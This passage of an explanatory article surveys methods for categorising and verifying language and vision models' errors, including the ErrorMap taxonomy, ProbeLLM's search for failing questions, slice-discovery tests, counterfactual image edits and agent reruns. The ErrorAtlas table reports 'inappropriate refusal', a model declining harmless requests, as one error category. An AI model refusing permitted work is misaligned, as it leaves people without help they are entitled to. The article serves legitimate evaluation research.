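Those generators still have marked weaknesses. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image ranged from 0% to 100% across task categories, and from 40% to 71% across three broader groups. Some categories appear to be small, so the extremes may partly be due to chance.

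## Sorting the wrong answers of language models into categories

A language model that answers in free text usually writes out its steps, and a reader can often see which step went wrong. Categories can therefore describe the mistake as well as the subject of the question. An image classifier outputs only a label, so one has to look for a pattern in the images it misclassifies.

### One wrong answer, two categories

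Suppose a language model is asked for the probability that two balls drawn at random from a bag of five red and four blue balls are both red. It writes 5/9 × 4/8 = 20/72 = 5/16. The method is right, but 20/72 equals 5/18. This is a probability error if wrong answers are sorted by the topic of the question, but an arithmetic error if they are sorted by the mistake in the answer. A developer might respond to the first label by training the model on more probability problems, and to the second by giving it a calculator.

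Made-up results for 300 questions show why it helps to record both.

| Subject | Questions | Errors | Arithmetic slips | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 100 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Percentages | 100 | 28 | 25 | 3 |
| Logic puzzles | 100 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 300 | 63 | 49 | 14 |

Probability questions have an error rate of 30%, against 21% overall, mostly because of arithmetic slips. Without the slips, the rate would be 6%, about the same as for logic puzzles. Arithmetic slips have an error coverage of 49/63 = 78% but, like "confusion between similar classes" on ImageNet, no meaningful error rate. Turning them into a failure mode requires finding the kind of question that provokes them. Here it is "questions that require calculation", which has an error rate of 58/200 = 29%.

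### ErrorMap, step by step

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) introduced ErrorMap, a method that automatically sorts models' wrong answers by the type of mistake. It works on any benchmark run that has saved the models' answers.

1. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. The other models' answers help most when the reference is only a letter or a number.
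2. The judge lists what a correct answer needs and checks the wrong answer against each item, quoting passages as evidence.
3. It picks the first major error, summarizes it and gives it a short label. ErrorMap uses the first error because later steps tend to inherit it.
4. The model reads the labels in batches of 500, drafts categories from the first batch and revises them as it reads more. There can be at most 25.
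5. It assigns each label to one category.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 within each category, which gives up to three levels.

One published example asks for all positive whole numbers a, b and c with a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The three solutions are the orderings of 10, 10 and 1. A version of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found all three in its working but gave only one as its final answer. The judge also noted that the model had never checked whether the largest number could be 9. That omission came earlier but did no harm, since 9 doesn't lead to a solution. The judge chose the label "Incomplete solution set". Picking the first *major* error therefore requires judging which mistakes mattered.

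Steps 4 to 6 use only the labels, so a vague label can put an error in the wrong category even if the judge's summary was accurate.

### The categories of ErrorAtlas

To build a general taxonomy, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in total. The analysis took about three hours and produced ErrorAtlas, which has 17 top-level categories.

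| Category | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | Leaves out something the task asked for | 15.6% |
| Specification misinterpretation | Misunderstands the task | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | Draws a wrong inference | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | Mistakes one thing or concept for another | 9.0% |
| Computation error | Gets a calculation wrong | 8.5% |
| Output formatting error | Breaks a formatting rule | 7.7% |
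| Irrelevant content | Adds material nobody asked for | 7.1% |
| Factual error | States something false | 5.7% |
| Incomplete reasoning | Skips a necessary step or justification | 5.0% |
| Counting error | Counts too many or too few cases | 4.7% |
| Answer selection error | Picks an option that doesn't match the solution | 4.4% |
| Naming or symbol error | Uses a wrong name or symbol, often in code | 3.2% |
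| Tool usage error | Calls the wrong tool or none | 2.8% |
| Unit conversion error | Converts a measure wrongly | 1.8% |
| Inappropriate refusal | Declines a harmless request | 1.4% |
| False positive detection | Reports an error that isn't there | 1.0% |
| Error detection failure | Overlooks an error that is there | 0.7% |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues highlight the first two categories, which are common but little studied. The list of categories is more informative than the exact shares. The shares seem to be averages across datasets rather than shares of all the errors, since three reasoning benchmarks alone contain 947 logical reasoning errors, while 9.1% of all 7,000 errors would be only about 640. They also depend on the mix of tasks. Fourteen of the 35 datasets test whether a model can call software functions correctly, and eight are medical. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude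 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024, so the proportions may differ for newer ones.

Once the categories are fixed, comparing two models takes only the judge's analysis and the assignment step. On one group of benchmarks, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8% higher on average than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash and made notably fewer computation and incomplete-reasoning errors. A team whose task involves no calculation might therefore save money by using Flash.

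According to Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, about 44% of the errors on three reasoning benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH) were not mainly reasoning errors. Their counts give this figure if reasoning covers logical reasoning errors (35%), incorrect identification (mixing up concepts, 12%), misinterpretation (misreading the task, 6%) and incomplete reasoning (3%). The figure falls to 22% if calculation also counts as reasoning, and rises to 62% if incorrect identification and misinterpretation don't count. A low score on a reasoning benchmark can therefore have several causes, but the share of errors attributed to reasoning is partly a matter of definition.

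### Checking the labels

To check the assignments, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues showed another judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, errors with two categories each: the assigned one and another picked at random. The judge chose the assigned category in 92% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This is an easy test, because a random alternative usually has nothing to do with the error. Suppose ErrorMap files the slip in the ball problem, a computation error, under "logical reasoning error". The judge will still prefer that category to "tool usage error" or "inappropriate refusal". Only one of the 16 possible alternatives, "computation error", would expose the mistake. Even if ErrorMap gave every error its second-best category, a perfect judge would prefer the assigned one in 15 of 16 cases, or 94%. The 92% result rules out random assignment, but it can't show whether ErrorMap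 confuses similar categories. Offering the judge all 17 categories would be a harder test.

In another check, Qwen2.5 read the first judge's analysis of each error and accepted about 91% of them. Neither check used human labels.

MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions that tests knowledge and reasoning. Its creators sorted wrong answers by GPT-4o by hand and attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to a lack of specific knowledge, 12% to calculation, 4% to misunderstanding the question and 10% to other causes. ErrorMap, run on the same benchmark, also produced five categories: logical reasoning error, factual error, mathematical mistake, prompt misinterpretation and incomplete answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that its distribution of errors is similar to the manual one, except that two of ErrorMap's categories correspond to a single manual category and ErrorMap has no "other" category.

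ErrorMap produced nearly the same list as the manual one without being given it, which is encouraging. But similar totals are weaker evidence than agreement on individual errors. Two people who assigned the manual categories at random, in the manual proportions, would get matching totals but agree on only about 30% of the errors.

The available categories also affect the diagnosis. With ErrorAtlas's fixed list, only 3% of the errors on the three reasoning benchmarks were classified as factual, while people attributed 35% of the errors on MMLU-Pro to missing knowledge. Part of the difference comes from Omni-MATH, whose math problems require few facts. But some errors caused by missing knowledge may also have been classified as "incorrect identification" or "logical reasoning error".

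### ProbeLLM searches for more failures

ErrorMap sorts the errors that a benchmark produces. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also looks for new ones. A second model, usually GPT-5.2, writes new questions based on benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong. The second model can run Python code and search the web to check its reference answers. A judge then compares the tested model's answers with these references.

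ProbeLLM searches in two ways. The "macro" search groups the questions asked so far, shows GPT-5.2 one from each group and asks for a question on a different topic. The "micro" search makes small changes to one question, such as swapping a name or a number, to see whether the model fails again. To decide which question to build on next, ProbeLLM uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that treats each new question as a branch of an earlier one and gives each branch v a score:

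$$\text{score}(v)=\frac{E(v)}{N(v)}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

N(v) is the number of times the search has gone through v, E(v) is how many of those attempts ended in a failure, and u is the question v came from. The first term favors questions that have led to many failures, and the second favors questions the search has rarely tried.

Suppose question A has led to 6 failures in 10 attempts and question B to 1 in 2, and both came from a question with 12 attempts. With β = 1, A scores 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10 and B scores 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the search tries B next. With β = 0.1, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.61, so the search continues with A. ProbeLLM uses the same rule to choose between the macro and micro searches.

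### From failures to failure modes

ProbeLLM next groups the failures. GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the reference answer, and ProbeLLM embeds this description together with the question. Embedding only the questions would group the failures by subject. With the descriptions included, two probability questions can be put in different groups if the model made a slip on one and used a wrong method on the other.

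The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense regions and leaves out isolated failures, so nobody has to set the number of groups. To name a group, a language model reads a few failures from the group's center and a few from its edge. Each failure from the edge comes with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. This contrast is meant to keep the description from being too broad. For example, if the tested model fails on long chains of bit operations but gets a single operation right, the description should mention the length of the chain.

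In one failure mode, the task was to design database tables for a public library. The tested model put authors in their own table but also kept an author column in the books table, so a name change has to be made in both tables. The description of this failure mode specifies both a kind of question and a kind of mistake, which makes it more useful for predicting failures than "computation error" alone.

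Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, with 100 search steps for each of five benchmarks. The models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark. These figures are poor estimates of error rates in ordinary use, because the search concentrates on questions the model is likely to fail. On average, a new question cost less than ten cents to write and check.

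For four of the models, Huang and colleagues compared the groups that ProbeLLM found with those they got by clustering failures on existing benchmarks.

| Tested model | Groups from benchmarks (average size) | Groups from ProbeLLM (average size) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 (30) | 10 (11) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 (60) | 19 (13) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (114) | 11 (14) |
| Ministral 14B | 6 (25) | 18 (11) |

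Smaller groups are usually easier to describe. But the micro search deliberately produces variants of the same question, which form dense groups, so some of the additional groups may come from the search procedure rather than from distinct weaknesses.

Many failures also don't fit any group. Huang and colleagues report the share for five models, and it ranges from 32% to 51%. On Llama 3.1 8B, their system left 37% of failures ungrouped, while AutoDetect, an earlier system, left 61%.

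Five annotators judged the reference answer correct for about 94% of the generated questions. A correct answer to one of the remaining 6% counts as a failure, so for a model with an error rate of 32%, up to a fifth of the apparent failures could come from wrong reference answers.

The annotators were also shown four failures from one group and one from another, and they picked out the odd one in 93% of cases, compared with 20% by guessing. The groups are therefore coherent, but their members may not share a cause, since annotators could pick out a question about databases from questions about bit operations by its subject alone. They rated the descriptions 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness to the examples.

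### What "73% visual perception" means

A headline figure doesn't always show whether its categories describe questions or mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, and reports that visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Its categories describe the questions, because the researchers derived 23 narrow abilities from 500 pilot questions and then wrote each new question to test one of them. The 73% therefore most likely counts all wrong answers to perception questions, whether or not a perceptual mistake caused them. It is also an error coverage, so it depends on how many of the questions are visual.

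When each question is written to test one ability, a wrong answer is better evidence of which ability failed, but it isn't proof. One question in the category "object counting" asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground do *not* have steam rising from them. A model could see every mug correctly but overlook the "not". Another question asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and a model could name the colors correctly but choose the wrong letters. Still, Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less on the visual questions than on text, as one would expect if the models were misreading the images.

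Studies that assign a cause to each wrong answer show that sorting failures by question type can give very different results from sorting them by cause. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive puzzles, some of which require mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object. Sorted by question type, all 63 failures on those puzzles would count as reasoning failures, but 35 of them came from misreading the picture. Across all the puzzles, perception errors caused 57% of the failures.

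*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring things that the image doesn't show directly, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failures were attributed to the same cause. The models may well share these weaknesses, but a judge that sees the same question repeatedly may also repeat the same explanation.

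### When the judge's explanation is wrong

A judge that is given the correct answer can almost always find some difference between it and the wrong answer, and that difference may look like a cause of the error. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say that the other models' correct answers are for comparison, not for diagnosing root causes. Two of their published examples illustrate the problem.

One MMLU-Pro question quotes a 1931 speech in which Stalin says that Russia was beaten for its backwardness, and asks which later Soviet decision the speech best supports. DeepSeek-V3 chose the launch of Sputnik, but the correct answer was the creation of the Warsaw Pact. The judge labeled the error a misinterpretation of the historical context. It said that the answer never mentioned the Warsaw Pact, which showed that the model had missed the theme of security, but the answer had discussed the pact as a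 military alliance and rejected it. The label may still be right, but part of the judge's evidence for it is false.

The other example asks how many regions nine planes create. The model answered 166 instead of 48, and the judge attributed the error to a formula that applies only to planes in general position (no two are parallel and no more than three meet at a point). But for nine planes that formula gives 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130, so the model must have made at least one other mistake, which the judge's summary leaves out.

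An accurate description of a wrong answer may not explain why the model gave it. ProbeLLM's description of the library failure adds that the model seems to copy common database templates without checking the rules. The tables show the redundant column, but not whether the model was copying a template. Some errors also fit several categories equally well. If a model writes that messenger RNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, it may have learned a false fact or confused two molecules, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues point out. When they reworded their judge's instructions, it named a different error in about a quarter of the cases they checked by hand.

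Comparing the judge with people can catch some of these mistakes. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati et al., 2026) did this for physics and geometry problems with diagrams. The judge, GPT-4V, agreed well with four annotators. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for reasoning errors and 0.77 for perception errors. This is better evidence than a test that requires choosing between the assigned category and a random one.

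However, people and judges can agree on a plausible but wrong explanation. When Jaiswal and colleagues replaced the diagrams with correct, human-written descriptions, the five models solved between 7% and 61% of the physics problems they had failed. Llama 4 Maverick solved only 7%, so correcting its reading of the diagrams would have fixed few of its wrong answers, even if a judge found many misreadings.

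## Testing whether a proposed category is a real weakness

A category can fit a group of errors perfectly without being a failure mode. Suppose an image classifier is right on 70% of the images in a class. A slice discovery method returns a group of 14 snow scenes from that class, 12 of them misclassified, so snow looks like an obvious weakness. An engineer then collects 60 new snow scenes, and the classifier gets 20 of them wrong. Its accuracy on the new scenes is 67%, about 3 points below the class average, compared with 14% in the original group.

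The group was misleading because the method selected images that the classifier gets wrong. If the dataset contains 300 snow scenes and the classifier fails on 100 of them, the method can easily find 12 errors that look alike. All 14 images show snow, but they don't represent snow scenes in general. Johnson and colleagues expect this problem from any method designed to return groups with many errors.

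### Small groups with terrible scores

In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on tables of records, such as census data, where a subgroup might be "married women". They searched one part of each dataset for the subgroups with the lowest AUC and tested those subgroups on another part. For each subgroup, they drew 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance and counted how often a random group's AUC was as low.

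In a plain search on five datasets, only one of the 25 worst-looking subgroups passed this test. The subgroups had 22 to 29 records on average, close to the search's minimum of 20. In the census data, their AUC averaged 0.95 below the overall value. Judging from the published class shares, though, a typical subgroup had only about one record of its rarer class, so its AUC depended almost entirely on where the model had ranked that record. Failing the test doesn't prove that a subgroup is a fluke, because two dozen records are rarely enough to tell.

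Siegl and colleagues then changed the search to favor larger and more balanced subgroups. In the census data, 99 of the 100 subgroups it returned passed the test. The top five had 6,753 records on average, and their AUC was only 0.05 below the overall value, so the real weaknesses were much milder than the apparent ones. On a dataset with only 690 records, none of the 41 subgroups passed.

### A user study of 180 hypotheses

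Many evaluations of slice discovery stop once someone finds a description that fits the group. Johnson and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identified real weaknesses in the model. They trained a network to recognize objects in everyday photographs and chose five classes (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). For each class, they took four groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four made of randomly chosen images in which the network had missed the object, for a total of 60 groups.

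The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups of images, four from each source, without knowing which source a group came from. For each group, they looked at 20 images, with the errors outlined in red, and described one kind of image they thought the network did worse on. They also marked the images that matched their description. Three participants saw each group, and together the participants produced 180 hypotheses.

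To test a hypothesis, the researchers had CLIP rank the images of the class by similarity to the description. They went through the 80 most similar images and kept up to 40 that matched the description. They then compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 images that CLIP rated most similar to the class name. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the matching images. They dropped 44 hypotheses that had fewer than 15 matching images, which left 136 to test.

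Of these, 51% were correct. The share was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The analysis treats the hypotheses as independent, although each participant wrote 12 and each group produced three, so even that result is somewhat less certain than its p-value of 0.0007 suggests.

A hypothesis was no more likely to be correct when its description matched more of the group's images. The correlation between the number of matching images and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses for Domino and PlaneSpot were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses for these two methods. Participants found the two methods' groups about equally easy to describe, and an average of 12.9 images matched for Domino and 12.8 for PlaneSpot. Coherence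 therefore can't explain why Domino's groups led to more correct hypotheses.

Each group had three readers, and their descriptions were equivalent for only 10 of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot (25%), including one that all three described as broccoli on pizza. For another 12 groups, all three descriptions differed. Some of the disagreement may come from groups that mix two failure modes. In a pilot study, participants had written descriptions such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal", but the main study allowed only one concept, so readers of the same group may have described different failure modes. When readers disagree, a team can test each description separately.

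### How the choice of test images changes the verdict

The share of correct hypotheses also depended on how the researchers found the test images and what they compared them with. The network recognized 88% of the broccoli images that CLIP rated as typical, but only 58% of all broccoli images. If it recognized 50% of the images of a certain kind of broccoli picture, its accuracy would be 38 points below the first figure and 8 points below the second, so the hypothesis that this kind is a weakness would be correct only by the first comparison.

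Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the test in two other ways. One compared the matching images with the whole class. The other also changed the search, ranking images by how much better the description fitted them than the class name did.

| Source of the groups | Compared with typical images | Compared with whole class | Changed search, whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
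| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The order of the three sources stayed the same, so that order is more trustworthy than any single percentage. In a small trial with five descriptions, the network recognized 47% of the matching images from the ordinary search and 30% of those from the changed search. This 17-point difference is nearly as large as the gap a hypothesis needed to count as correct.

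The study covers one network, five object classes and students who saw a fixed grid of 20 images. Doctors looking at X-rays, for example, might form better hypotheses because they know the subject. Domino may also have had an advantage, because it groups images by CLIP embeddings and CLIP selected the test images. The test images apparently came from the same data that the methods had searched, so they could have included some of the original errors, which would make the hypotheses look more accurate than they were.

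### Collecting fresh examples

To avoid this last problem, an engineer should set aside part of the data before the search begins, and then define the category so that a stranger could apply it. Johnson and colleagues warned participants against descriptions such as "small tennis rackets", because readers would disagree about what counts as small, and suggested "tennis rackets designed for children" instead. For "people feeding a giraffe", their labeling guide required the picture to show a person, with food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth.

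Whoever decides which images match the category shouldn't see whether the model got them right. Suppose that besides the 60 clear snow scenes there are 20 borderline ones with a little frost, and the model fails on seven of those 20. If the labeler counts those seven as snow but not the other 13, the errors rise from 20 of 60 to 27 of 67. Accuracy then falls from 67% to 60%, and the gap grows from 3 points to 10 because of the labeling alone.

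A random sample of the class is the safest source of examples, but it can take a lot of work. If 5% of the images show snow, someone has to look at about 1,200 images to find 60 snow scenes. A similarity search is faster, but it tends to favor certain kinds of images, so the comparison images should come from the same kind of search.

A model can also do the matching, but its mistakes may then create or hide a gap. One safeguard is to check that errors rise with the matching score, as *GH-ESD* does. This check identified failure modes slightly better than a fixed error-rate threshold, with an F1 score 3.7% higher on average.

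### Putting an interval around the gap

The same accuracy gap is stronger evidence when it is measured on more examples. *FreaAI* (2021) describes a slice of 21 records whose low accuracy had a p-value of about 0.19, which means accuracy would be at least as low on about one in five random sets of 21 records. The table below shows 95% Wilson intervals for the snow example, treating the class accuracy of 70% as exact.

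| Fresh snow scenes | Errors | Accuracy (interval) | Gap in points (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% (30% to 70%) | 20 (0 to 40) |
| 60 | 30 | 50% (38% to 62%) | 20 (8 to 32) |
| 240 | 120 | 50% (44% to 56%) | 20 (14 to 26) |
| 60 | 20 | 67% (54% to 77%) | 3 (−7 to 16) |

The last row is the example from the beginning. Its result rules out a gap of 20 points but not one of 10, so an engineer who cares about a 10-point gap needs more snow scenes. With the 15 to 40 images per hypothesis that Johnson and colleagues used, the margin of error is roughly 15 to 23 points. Many of their verdicts on individual hypotheses could therefore be wrong, even if the averages for the three sources are informative.

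With large samples, by contrast, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so it helps to decide before the test how large a gap would be worth acting on.

### Correcting for many candidates

An engineer who tests many categories will find some false weaknesses by chance. If 50 categories have no real gap and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tests will produce 2.5 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%.

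The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 50 categories needs a p-value of at most 0.001. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it also misses many real failure modes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false finds among all the finds. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that meets

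$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

where k is the position in the list and m is the number of tests. All categories up to that position count as finds. Suppose the five smallest of 50 p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028, 0.0039 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first five positions are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005, so the first four categories pass. Under the Bonferroni correction, only the first would.

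Categories often overlap, as "snow" and "snow at dusk" do, so their tests aren't independent. Siegl and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which works under any dependence but is stricter. For 50 tests, it divides the limits by about 4.5, and none of the categories in the example would pass. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* uses alpha-investing instead, in which each test uses up part of an error budget and each discovery adds to it. This suits a search that tests the most promising slices first, because early discoveries increase the budget for later tests.

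Holding out data makes all these corrections milder. A search may cover millions of combinations, but if it yields only 50 candidates to test on the held-out data, the correction has to account for just those 50.

### Looking for counter-examples

Tools that help people check a hypothesis usually retrieve more images like the ones that suggested it. Johnson and colleagues propose also showing evidence against the hypothesis, so that users don't just confirm what they already believe. In the snow example, the engineer would also look at the 40 snow scenes that the classifier got right. If most of them show snow on the ground, while most of the 20 errors show falling snow, "snowfall" may be a better category. But the engineer used these 60 images to form the new hypothesis, so testing it requires another fresh sample.

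### Changing only the named feature

A classifier that does much worse on fresh images of snowfall may be failing because the images are darker or blurrier, rather than because of the falling snow. Testing whether the snow is the cause requires changing only the snow.

*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa et al., 2026) used such edits to test the explanations that vision-language models give for their answers. It asked a model which visual features supported its answer, had an image editor change one of them, and asked again. One model identified a racket and cited its strings as evidence. When the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, responded consistently to about 60% of the edits.

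Image editors often change more than they should, so Ding and colleagues checked each edit automatically. An edit passed if it changed more than 10% of the pixels in the target region and fewer than 30% of the pixels outside it. Two people who judged the same edits agreed with the check in 90% and 95% of cases. The 30% limit is loose, though, since an edit could change a quarter of the background and still pass.

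A model may rely on a feature even if editing that feature doesn't change its answer. For example, a model that recognizes cars by their headlights, tires and windshields can still recognize one without headlights. Ding and colleagues therefore count an unchanged answer as consistent if the rest of the picture supports it. They treat an inconsistent response as evidence of a problem, but take a consistent one to mean only that this edit didn't reveal a problem.

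A changed answer can be misleading too, because editing may make an image harder to read. In 48 driving scenes, Ding and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B how many axles a vehicle had. Its accuracy fell from 69.0% on the original images to 34.5% after edits related to the axles. The model may have relied on how many axles such vehicles usually have, but it may also have struggled to read the edited images.

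A placebo can help separate these explanations. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) uses one to find out why language-model agents fail at security tasks. Each task runs three times under otherwise identical conditions: once without help, once with a hint about the suspected obstacle, and once with a similar message with no useful information. To support the suspected explanation, the hint has to help more than the uninformative message.

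The same design works for images. Suppose an engineer makes two edited versions of each of 40 snowfall images, one with the snow removed and one, the placebo, with an equally large but irrelevant change. The classifier gets only the snow-free version right for nine images and only the placebo right for one. For the other 30, it gets both versions right or both wrong. McNemar's exact test, which *Beyond End-to-End Success* also uses, excludes those 30. If both edits worked equally well, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time, so the snow probably matters.

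### Letting an agent run the experiments

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA, a system that automates this kind of testing. A language model suggests a feature that a vision model may rely on, then generates and edits images to test the idea. Once it reaches a conclusion, it generates new images with and without the feature. If the vision model's scores for the two sets don't differ enough, SAIA revises its hypothesis and tries again, usually for two to four rounds. SAIA found, for example, that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

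The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with planted dependencies, and separately on ten models that each relied on two features. When a model needed both features, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both in four of five cases. When either feature was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Confirming that a model relies on one feature therefore doesn't rule out that it also relies on another.

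SAIA's results depend on the quality of the generated images and on the language model's expectations. It did worse on unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when men wear the apron. The final test is also less strict than making a single edit to one image, because the images with and without the feature are separate pictures that may differ in other ways.

### Inserting and removing reasoning errors

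For language models, the equivalent of editing an image is inserting or removing a particular kind of mistake. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) did this with math problems, logic questions and questions about computer code. It grouped similar problems and had a language model compare wrong answers with reference solutions to find recurring failure modes. For each of six groups, it then selected five failure modes, added them to cases the model had solved, and removed or simplified them in cases the model had failed. If this changed the problem, it recalculated the correct answer.

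Several failure modes can occur together, so their separate effects don't simply add up. Yang divides the total effect among them with Shapley values:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

F is the set of failure modes, S is a combination that doesn't include mode i, and v(S) is the model's result when the modes in S are present. The formula averages the effect of adding mode i over all possible orders of adding the modes.

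With two failure modes, you can calculate Shapley values by hand. Suppose the error rate is 10% with neither mode, 40% with a wrong area calculation, 30% with an overlooked constraint, and 50% with both. The area mistake adds 30 percentage points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. The overlooked constraint adds 20 or 10, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the full increase of 40 points.

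| Group of problems | Failure mode with the largest effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Prealgebra | Area calculation | 0.37 |
| Algebra | Application of formulas | 0.32 |
| Code with loops and recursion | Unconditional update of a variable | 0.27 |
| Logical reasoning | Overlooking constraints | 0.25 |
| Spatial and temporal reasoning | None clearly dominant | 0.18 |
| Code with simple functions | Three modes tied | 0.13 |

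Yang defines v as correctness, which would give harmful modes negative values. The published values are positive, so they presumably measure how far accuracy falls. If so, adding the area-calculation mode lowers accuracy by 37 points on average.

This is better evidence of an effect than finding the same mistake in many wrong answers. But it doesn't show how often the model makes the mistake on its own. If someone inserts a wrong area into a solution, the final answer will often be wrong even if the model rarely miscalculates areas. Removing a failure mode can also make the whole problem easier, so accuracy might rise for a different reason. A placebo that simplifies an unrelated part of the problem would help rule this out.

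The values also have no confidence intervals, so small differences between modes may be due to chance. Five modes produce 32 combinations, and each additional mode doubles that number, which limits how many modes the method can compare.

### Rerunning an agent from the suspected mistake

An agent that works in many steps may recover from a mistake, so an error in its log may not be why it failed. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) therefore inserts known faults, such as an outdated fact in a retrieved document, and lets the agent continue. If the agent still reaches the right answer, the fault was not enough to cause a failure in that run.

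*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from the failed runs of a system with several cooperating agents. A language model suggested which step had gone wrong and how to correct the instructions or the plan. The system then reran the task three times from that step with the correction applied. The diagnosis counted as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the correction in at least two runs but made little or no additional progress.

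The reruns confirmed 49 of 234 hypotheses on three sets of tasks, partly confirmed 16 and refuted 46. One refuted hypothesis was that an agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened it, and telling the agent to open the file again didn't help. The other 123 remained undecided, often because the agents couldn't carry out the correction.

Even a successful correction doesn't identify a single cause, since Ma and colleagues found that several corrections could each repair the same failure. Agents also vary from run to run, so some might have succeeded on a second try without any correction. Rerunning the task from the same step with a placebo correction would show how often this happens.

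When a task is hard to rerun, for example because it involves browsing the web, *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model predict whether a correction would have worked. This prediction is another hypothesis, because nobody has observed the result.

*CARE* (2026), which deals with customer-service agents, recommends rerunning a failure while varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If this doesn't isolate a cause, the failure keeps the label "unknown". Without this procedure, a team might train the model to work around a broken tool.

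## Measuring whether the categories are stable

A category can describe a real weakness and still be missing the next time someone runs the method. Suppose an engineer runs the method on a classifier's errors in January, and "snow" is one of the 10 categories it finds. In June, the engineer runs it on a new version and gets 12 categories, but "snow" isn't among them. The new version may handle snow better, but a second run on the old version might also have left out "snow".

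To find out, the engineer has to change one thing at a time.

| What changes | What a different list would mean |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | The method itself is noisy |
| The sample of errors | The sample is too small, or the errors come from a different source |
| The model that describes the errors | The categories depend partly on the describing model |
| The model under study | Its weaknesses may have changed |

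Differences between the lists can be evidence about the classifier only in the last row, and only if they are larger than in the other three cases. Stable categories aren't necessarily right, since a clustering algorithm with a fixed seed returns the same groups every time, even if they are meaningless.

### Agreement of assignments

The adjusted Rand index measures how similarly two runs group the same errors, whatever the groups are called. Suppose two runs sort 12 errors as follows, with the first run's categories in the rows and the second run's in the columns.

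| | Winter weather | Low light | Camera motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Night | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Blur | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Twelve errors form 66 pairs. The first run puts 18 pairs in the same group, the second run 19, and 15 of these pairs are together in both. With groups of the same sizes but random members, about 18 × 19/66 ≈ 5.2 pairs would be together in both. The index divides the excess over chance by the largest excess that the formula allows:

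$$\text{ARI}=\frac{15-5.2}{\tfrac{1}{2}(18+19)-5.2}\approx 0.74$$

The score is corrected for chance, so identical groupings score 1 and random ones about 0. The correction matters because any grouping with several categories separates most pairs, so even unrelated groupings agree on many of them. Here the two runs agree on 59 of the 66 pairs, or 89%, which overstates how similar the groupings are.

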